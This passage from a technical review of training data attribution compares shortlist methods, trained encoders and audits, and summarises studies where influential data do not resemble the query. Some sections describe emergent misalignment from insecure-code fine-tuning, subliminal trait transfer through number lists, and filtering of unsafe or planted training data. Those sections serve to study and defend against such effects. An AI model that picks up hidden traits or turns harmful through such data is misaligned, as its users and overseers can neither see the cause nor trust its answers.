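| 500 | 3.51 | 4.88 | 5.28 | 5.83 |
| 1,000 | 3.46 | 5.55 | 6.44 | 7.13 |
| 4,000 | 3.47 | 8.02 | 9.35 | 10.70 |

Training closed about half the gap between the original features and AbU+. The improvement was smaller when measured by how much the generated image changed. At 1,000 removals, the squared error between the old and new images was 5.30 both before and after training the encoder, compared with 6.20 for AbU+. The encoder takes 19 milliseconds per query and AbU+ takes over two hours, so losing some accuracy may be acceptable. But AbU+ on a DINO shortlist, at 15 minutes per query, raised the loss more than the encoder alone did at all three removal sizes. The obvious next step would be to run AbU+ on a shortlist from the trained encoder, but Wang and colleagues don't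 report trying it.

### Training without a neighbour shortlist

TIDE, the encoder in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, learns from a teacher that compares gradients, so one gradient per image is enough to score every pair in a training batch. TIDE therefore avoids choosing candidates by similarity. A batch of 256 images gives 65,280 scored pairs, counting each direction separately. Even pairs of images that look nothing alike get real scores instead of an assumed worst rank.

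Random batches contain few strong influences. If 1,000 of 118,000 images matter to a given image, a batch of 256 will contain about two of them on average. TIDE's loss gives extra weight to mistakes near the top of each ranking, partly because the paper argues that Wang and colleagues' loss treats all ranks alike and doesn't constrain the top enough. The extra weight matters more for a final ranking than for a shortlist, which only has to include the first thousand, in any order.

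The paper tested TIDE by removing each method's top images and retraining, then measuring how clearly the regenerated images differed from those regenerated after random removals. A score of 0.5 means no better than random removal, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Training images | DINO | Teacher | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 0.631 | 0.835 | 0.858 |
| ArtBench-10, paintings | 0.567 | 0.889 | 0.850 |
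| MSCOCO, captioned photographs | 0.731 | 0.783 | 0.748 |

TIDE was far better than DINO on the first two collections. On MSCOCO, the one that Wang and colleagues also used, the difference was 0.017, less than the standard error of either score. The paper does not compare TIDE with their encoder.

### Influcoder: learning from gradient cosines

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) applied the same idea to language models. Its teacher is the cosine between the gradients of two examples, with no curvature term. The gradients are computed only for small add-on matrices (LoRA) and only on the response, not the prompt. As with TIDE, gradients give many labels for little computation. In the main ranking experiment, gradients for 3,000 training examples and 1,500 queries gave 4.5 million scored pairs, without a shortlist.

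The loss has two equally weighted parts. The first is one minus the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true cosines in a batch, which rewards matching the overall pattern but gives no extra weight to the most influential examples. The second converts each query's scores into proportions that add up to 1, with higher scores getting larger shares, and penalises differences between the predicted and true proportions. In the experiments below, a quarter of the training examples in each batch came from the top of the teacher's rankings, so that the encoder was trained on enough strong influences.

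Kachler and colleagues ran the safety-filtering and altered-fact tasks from DATE-LM, the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, with the model Pythia-1B. The safety-filtering task had 66 unsafe examples among about 10,000, and the altered-fact task had 5,473 candidates. The safety scores are again areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Method | Unsafe examples | The same, with refusals added | Altered facts in top 50 | Altered facts, MRR |
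|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.295 | 0.292 | 34.9% | 0.583 |
| Encoder before training | 0.554 | 0.544 | 27.9% | 0.753 |
| Influcoder | 0.714 | 0.646 | 46.0% | 0.830 |
| LESS | 0.758 | 0.659 | 49.9% | 0.767 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.689 | 0.631 | 49.3% | 0.836 |

Influcoder came close to the gradient methods on both tasks and was much better than BM25 and the untrained encoder. Its lead over representation similarity is less certain, because Kachler and colleagues measured 0.422 and 0.404 for representation similarity on the two safety tests, but Jiao and colleagues had reported 0.672 and 0.498 for the same model.

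In the safety test, Influcoder may also have relied mainly on recognising toxic text rather than predicting influence, because the training data combined harmless conversations with examples from collections of toxic requests. WildGuard, a classifier built to detect unsafe text, scored 0.827 and 0.817 in Jiao and colleagues' version of the test. The altered facts are better evidence that Influcoder predicts influence, because the subject of the query is little help in finding them.

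On the safety test with refusals, Influcoder took 126 seconds to process the data after 247 seconds of setup, while LESS took 4,801 seconds. On the altered facts, it took 7 seconds after 462 seconds of setup, while LESS took 2,607 seconds. In the ranking experiment, a smaller version of the encoder was 35 times faster than LoGRA on Qwen3-4B, the model under study, and 18 times faster than LoGRA on a smaller model of the same family. When the gradient methods ran on the smaller model, the time saved made up for the setup after 7,100 examples for LESS and 25,000 for LoGRA.

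These advantages disappear on unfamiliar data. Kachler and colleagues trained one encoder on Dolly, a set of instructions with answers, and tested it on web pages from FineWeb, a pretraining corpus. The Spearman correlation with the teacher's ranking fell from 0.60 to 0.06, hardly better than chance. Even the 0.60 is for a fairly easy task, ranking examples by their average influence over all the queries. An encoder could do well at this by recognising data that are useful in general, but a shortlist has to contain the examples that matter for one query.

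Training the encoder on a sample of the corpus it will search could help, and would require computing only a few thousand gradients. But web text is so varied that a small sample would leave out many kinds of document, and the encoder might fail on those in the same way.

### Trained encoders as a first stage

A distilled encoder inherits its teacher's errors. Suppose 100 examples really matter to a query and the teacher ranks 60 of them highly. If the student's shortlist includes 80% of those 60, it contains 48 of the 100, plus any others it finds by chance. Recall measured against the teacher's ranking would reflect the 12 examples the student dropped but not the 40 the teacher missed. Influcoder's teacher misses any examples that rank highly only when the score takes curvature into account.

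Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder inherits AbU+'s failures, and suggest distilling better teachers as they become available. AirRep has no such teacher, but its labels also have errors, because they come from short runs on 1,000 examples, where an example may have a different effect than in a full training run.

A student can do as well as its teacher. TIDE scored slightly higher than its teacher on CIFAR-10, though the difference was within the margin of error. Learning from many noisy scores can average out some of the noise, but it can't correct errors the teacher makes consistently, such as underrating examples the model has already learned well.

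The encoders also differ in whether they must be retrained for each model. Sun and colleagues used one AirRep encoder, trained on results from Qwen2.5-0.5B, for models of up to seven billion parameters, where it matched the best gradient methods. It also predicted the behaviour of LLaMA-1B better than LoGRA, which used that model's own gradients. TIDE is specific to one model and one dataset. Influcoder learns from a particular model's gradients, but its setup takes only minutes, so making a new encoder for each model is practical.

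Reusing a text encoder across models saves time, but AirRep will then return the same candidates for a given query whichever model is being studied. Like Grosse and colleagues' word filter, it could therefore make two models look more alike than they are.

No one has reported the shortlist recall of these encoders. Influcoder's top-50 figure counts examples that contain the altered fact, which may not be the most influential ones, and the LDS doesn't identify individual examples. Wang and colleagues' average precision comes closest because it sets a minimum for recall, as it did for DINO. An average precision of 0.724 means that a shortlist of 10,000 contains at least 69% of AbU+'s top 1,000 images, and a shortlist of 4,000 contains at least 63%.

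This recall is higher than any reported in earlier sections for untrained proxies at a similar share of the training set, though AbU+ is a different reference and the test queries came from the same generator as the training queries. The measurement would be easy to make for text, because Kachler and colleagues already have the teacher's score for every pair of 800 training examples and 800 queries. Counting how many of each query's ten most influential examples are among the encoder's 80 nearest neighbours would give R@10 for a shortlist of a tenth of the data, without computing any more gradients.

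## Influential examples that do not resemble the query

Recall measures how many influential examples a shortlist loses, but not what they have in common. Studies that scored all of the training data, or a random sample of it, give some idea, because they found influential examples that share a procedure, a grammatical structure or an answer format with the query but not its subject. In subliminal learning, an extreme case, the training data have no visible connection to the behaviour they produce. Scoring a random sample of the excluded examples will reveal a large loss of this kind, but can't show that a shortlist contains a query's 100 most influential examples.

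### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Laura Ruis and colleagues studied two Cohere language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million passages of 512 tokens each, a sample with roughly the same mix of text as the full pretraining data. For each model, they used 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both.

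The researchers looked for each answer in the 500 most influential passages, the top 0.01% of the sample. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the reasoning questions, they found the steps of an answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Such steps were often elsewhere in the sample, however. When the researchers searched part of it, they found at least one step in a passage outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

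Many of the top passages instead showed how to do the calculation. The top 100 included code or mathematics for finding a slope for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line, with variables in place of numbers. A word filter might still find it, because its comments contain "slope" and "line". The filter would probably do worse on a question such as (7 − 4) × 7, where the most distinctive tokens are numbers and many of the useful passages contain similar arithmetic with other numbers.

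Ruis and colleagues also compared how all 5 million passages scored on different questions. For the smaller model, the average correlation between pairs of slope questions was 0.32, compared with 0.06 between pairs of factual questions. To check whether similar wording was the cause, they wrote control questions that looked the same but needed no calculation, such as one that gave the slope and then asked for it. That question's average correlation with the real slope questions was 0.05. The evidence was weaker for linear equations, where superficial similarity could explain most of the correlations.

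A passage that helps with one slope question tends to help with others. For a set of related queries, a researcher could score a large random sample of passages against a few of the queries, then add the top-scoring passages to the shortlists for the other queries.

Influence was spread over many passages. Among the top 500, it fell roughly as a power of rank, with an exponent between −0.32 and −0.38 on average. With an exponent of −0.36, the 500th passage has about a tenth as much influence as the first, and the top ten hold about 7% of the top 500's total. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, individual passages usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and their influence varied less between reasoning questions.

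Losing some of these passages would therefore matter little if the losses were random, but more if they removed a whole category. Text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, was at least 50 times as common among the top 50 passages for the reasoning questions as in the pretraining data. A proxy that ranked code and technical discussion low would give a false picture of how the model learned to calculate.

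The two models' rankings also differed greatly. Across 36 prompts given to both, the average correlation between their scores was 0.02. The highest was 0.19, on a prompt about the capital of Belgium, where both models gave exactly the same answer. These correlations cover all 5 million passages, most of them irrelevant, so the tops of the rankings may agree better. A proxy that uses only the text can't reflect any of the difference between the models.

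### What random sampling loses

A random sample isn't biased towards any kind of passage, but it leaves out most of the corpus. Suppose the corpus has 2 billion passages and we sample 5 million of them, or one in 400. If 100,000 passages explain how to calculate a slope, about 250 of them will be in the sample. If only 100 passages state an obscure fact, the sample has a 78% chance of containing none of them. Random sampling therefore works well for common procedures, while a word filter is better for rare facts with distinctive names.

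Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite explanation of their results is possible, with the models reasoning by relying on rare passages that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely because the top passages were clearly relevant and many of the answers were in the sample but weren't influential. The scores also contain some noise. For one slope question, for example, the larger model's top passage gave the times of a lunar eclipse in Kiribati.

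### Grammar without a shared subject

Grammar is a good test of similarity search, because sentences with the same structure can be about anything. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. They analysed the grammar of every sentence and, for each of four constructions, removed the sentences that contained it and trained a second model on the rest. With the two largest corpora, the second model's accuracy fell to chance or below for three of the four constructions, so the original model had learned those three from the removed sentences.

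Their test used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". For each pair, they ranked every training sentence by its influence on the right version minus its influence on the wrong one. They tested only pairs that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The table shows how many of the top ten sentences contained the removed construction or fact, for the best influence method and the largest corpus.

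| What they removed | Correct example | Influence, top ten | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with certain quantity words | There are few cars | up to 86% | lower |
| Question-word constructions | Which girls ran? | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts | Paris is in France | up to 35% | lower |

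BM25's perfect score on reflexives probably comes from the subtraction. The two versions differ only in the pronoun, so the other words cancel out and BM25 searches only for "himself". For this to work, Sindlinger and colleagues had to keep common function words in the BM25 index, though many search systems discard them.

A shortlist based on topic would probably work badly for queries that test grammar. For "The boy hurt himself", a general text encoder would tend to return passages about boys and injuries, but a sentence about a king who crowned himself uses the same grammar. The encoder would also give the grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the query nearly the same embedding, so their shortlists would be nearly the same.

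Many of the top sentences without the full construction still contained part of it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has a masculine pronoun that refers back to the boy. The study doesn't test whether removing these partial matches would affect the model, but Dai, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, then scored every sentence for its influence on 15 grammatical constructions. For each construction, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained the models.

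For all 15 constructions and all five models, accuracy on new test pairs fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the greatest word overlap lowered accuracy less, as did removing 60,000 sentences that contained the construction, which was possible for five of the 15.

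The influential sentences shared few words with the test pairs. Their average BM25 score was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the random sentences, and about half that of the sentences BM25 had selected. If the influential sentences outside BM25's selection scored like random ones, only about a tenth to a fifth of the 60,000 influential sentences could have been in the selection. That is more than the 2.5% expected by chance, but a BM25 shortlist of this size would still miss most of them. The influential sentences did share grammatical structure with the test pairs, meeting the individual grammatical conditions for a construction at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

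### Harmful behaviour from unrelated data

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow type of bad example, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested whether gradients can link the harmful answers to the bad examples. They collected harmful answers to non-programming questions from two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 similar but secure pieces of code by how closely their gradients matched those of the answers.

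A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The link is therefore imperfect even with gradients, but a text search would probably never find it, because a harmful answer about robbing a bank has almost nothing in common with a program that sets the wrong file permissions.

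Similarity inside the model can also fail to identify influential examples when their subject differs from the query's. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measured how strongly each training example activated a direction in the model associated with "evil" answers. This took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, removed the top-ranked examples and retrained. The fast methods based on this direction did better than influence functions when the harmful data were close to the test questions, as with bad medical advice. When the harmful data were mathematics problems that contained mistakes, the fastest method sometimes failed to identify them at all.

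Even among examples of bad advice, it is hard to tell from the text which are most influential. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) rated examples on features such as how wrong and how assertive they were. These ratings correlated somewhat with influence, but in retraining, choosing data by influence score worked better than choosing it by the ratings. The most influential examples also differed between models.

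### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, takes this to the limit. A model acquires a trait from data with no visible relation to the trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, followed the original procedure closely:

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as owls.
2. Ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and keep 30,000 answers that contain only numbers in the requested format.
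3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on these lists.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The students chose the teacher's animal far more often than before. With Llama 3.1 8B, they did so almost every time.

If the number lists were part of a larger training set and the query was the student's answer "owl", a text search would return passages about owls and other animals. It would have no basis for selecting the number lists, or for ranking the owl-loving teacher's lists above any others. A text encoder would represent a shuffled list in much the same way as the original, but shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. The effect also requires the student to start from the same model as the teacher, or one very close to it, so the signal depends on the model as well as the text.

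Embeddings from the model itself would probably not help either. Hadley and Gultepe compared the original model's average activations on a teacher's lists and on ordinary lists, and found no sign of the animal. When they had created the preference by adding a vector to the teacher's activations, the average gradient pointed partly in that vector's direction, clearly in Gemma 2B and less clearly in Llama. When they had created it with an instruction, the gradients contained no useful signal.

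These gradients measured the effect of changing the model's activations, not its weights, and the researchers averaged them over many examples. They therefore don't show whether influence scores could pick out individual lists. A full search might also miss these lists, but a similarity shortlist would exclude them before their influence was scored.

It is unclear how often this happens outside experiments. Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several smaller models, but *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small add-on matrices. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces it to a single direction in the teacher's activations. When the researchers removed that direction from the training data, the student no longer acquired the trait.

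### Gradients that match on style

Influence scores can also favour examples that share the query's answer format rather than its content. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, a choice of four letters, and JSON, and compared the gradients of the answers. After correcting for noise, they found that the average cosine similarity was near 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same format, but near zero between different formats of the same questions.

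The same bias appeared in the data that LESS selected for fine-tuning. For a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, examples with single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. Some of the correlations that Ruis and colleagues found also came from format. For the smaller model, the highest correlation between two factual questions was 0.63. One question was about the chemical symbol for gold and the other was about the common name for a housefly larva, but both answers were short sentences that ended with a word in quotation marks.

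If the query is a multiple-choice question about chemistry, a search by gradient alone might return multiple-choice questions about law. A semantic filter that first retrieves passages about chemistry would exclude most of these. But the law questions may have real influence, since they could have taught the model to answer with a letter. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the right format often improve benchmark scores. The filter is therefore useful for finding the examples that taught a model chemistry, but it would hide those that taught it the format.

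Another option is to change the query. EleutherAI's *Experiment Walkthroughs*, part of the documentation for the Bergson library, describes a test that uses facts written in two styles, Shakespearean and pirate. Each fact appears in only one style in training, and the query always uses the other, so a training example in the query's style must contain the wrong fact. The method that worked best, by a wide margin, rewrote the query as a plain question and answer, used only the gradient of the answer, and applied a curvature correction. This reduces the effect of style without excluding any training examples.

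### Auditing the excluded examples

A direct way to check a shortlist is to score some of the examples it left out. Suppose a training set has one million examples and the shortlist contains 10,000, so 990,000 are never scored. The audit has three steps:

1. Score the shortlist and note the influence of its 100th-best example.
2. Draw 5,000 of the excluded examples at random and score them in the same way.
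3. Count how many score higher than the shortlist's 100th-best.

Each sampled example represents 198 excluded ones. If exactly one of the 5,000 exceeds the threshold, the best estimate is that about 198 excluded examples do, with a 95% range of about 5 to 1,100.

Finding none is less reassuring than it sounds. If a share p of the excluded examples beats the threshold, the chance that a random sample of 5,000 contains none of them is about (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. The 95% upper limit on the number missed is therefore

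990,000 × 3/5,000 = 594

An exact calculation, which accounts for sampling without replacement, gives 591. Either way, the limit is nearly six times the size of the top 100, so the audit can't establish that the shortlist contains them. Even if the shortlist had missed all 100 and no other excluded example beat the threshold, the audit sample would contain none of them about 60% of the time.

Scoring a larger sample of the excluded examples only slowly improves an audit's chance of finding an influential one. The table shows how many of the 990,000 excluded examples an audit must score to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that is influential.

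| Influential examples missed | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 594 | about 5,000 |
| 100 | about 29,000 |
| 10 | about 256,000 |
| 1 | about 940,000 |

Ruling out even a single missed example therefore takes almost as much work as scoring the whole training set.

The audit is much better at detecting widespread omissions. The 60,000 influential sentences that Dai and colleagues removed were about 2.5% of their corpus. If a shortlist had left out all of them, a random sample of 5,000 would contain more than 120 of them. A small audit can therefore show that a shortlist is missing a common type of influential data, such as a grammatical structure, but it will usually miss a handful of planted documents.

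Sampling some groups more heavily can make better use of the same budget. For example, half the sample could come from the 50,000 examples ranked just below the cutoff and half from everything else. Each scored example must then be weighted by the number of excluded examples it represents in its group. Separate samples for code, other languages and different answer formats would also show where the shortlist misses influential examples.

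### Longer lists, several proxies and full scoring

The simplest remedy is a longer shortlist, which works well when the missing examples rank just below the cutoff. But recall may improve only slowly. In FastIF, a shortlist ten times as long only tripled it. If the proxy is unrelated to influence, as in subliminal learning, doubling the list may change nothing, which would wrongly suggest that the original list was long enough.

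Combining proxies can find examples that a longer list from a single proxy would miss. Suppose two proxies each find 30% of the influential examples. Together they find 51% if their successes are independent, but only 30% if they find the same ones. In one case from *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (2026), the five nearest neighbours by gradient and the five by BM25 shared only one example, though most examples in both lists had the same general kind of answer as the query.

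Word overlap should usually be one of the proxies. Quirke and colleagues' leaderboard for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text shows how much the loss on a query rises after retraining without the 1% of the data that each method ranks highest. Relative to random removal, the rise was 0.070 for EK-FAC, 0.062 for BM25 (a word-overlap score), 0.049 for a semantic search with an 8-billion-parameter encoder, and 0.021 for the plain gradient cosine. On ordinary text, word overlap selects data that matter nearly as much as the data EK-FAC selects.

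Adding a semantic encoder to BM25 may not help much with cases like insecure code, where neither the words nor the subject matches the query. Gradients from part of the model complement BM25 better. Reddy and colleagues computed compressed gradients for only the last four blocks of layers, so they could process all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were harder to attack than models trained on data filtered by a language model that read the text.

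A mixed shortlist could include large-gradient examples that a distance search misses, plus some random examples to check for influential ones that the proxies miss. If the total size is fixed, however, each added proxy leaves fewer places for the others. Three proxies sharing 10,000 places equally would get about 3,300 each, which may lower recall overall for a simple factual query.

Scoring the full training set for a few queries measures recall, which neither remedy does. The resulting rankings also show which influential examples each proxy misses and how much longer the shortlist would have to be to include them. The queries should be of different kinds, such as facts, calculations and unwanted behaviours, because good recall on one kind is little evidence of good recall on the others.

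Scoring a random tenth of a million-example training set for many queries takes much less computation than scoring the whole set. The sample's ten most influential examples for a query correspond roughly to the top 100 of the full million, and its 1,000 nearest neighbours correspond to a shortlist of 10,000. Counting how many of the ten are among the 1,000 therefore estimates R@100. Anders and colleagues' comparison of BM25 and influence on 100,000 documents had much the same design.

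Fifty queries would give 500 influential examples to check. If recall were 50%, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, or more if recall varied widely between queries. Each query would still have only ten examples, too few to certify its top 100.
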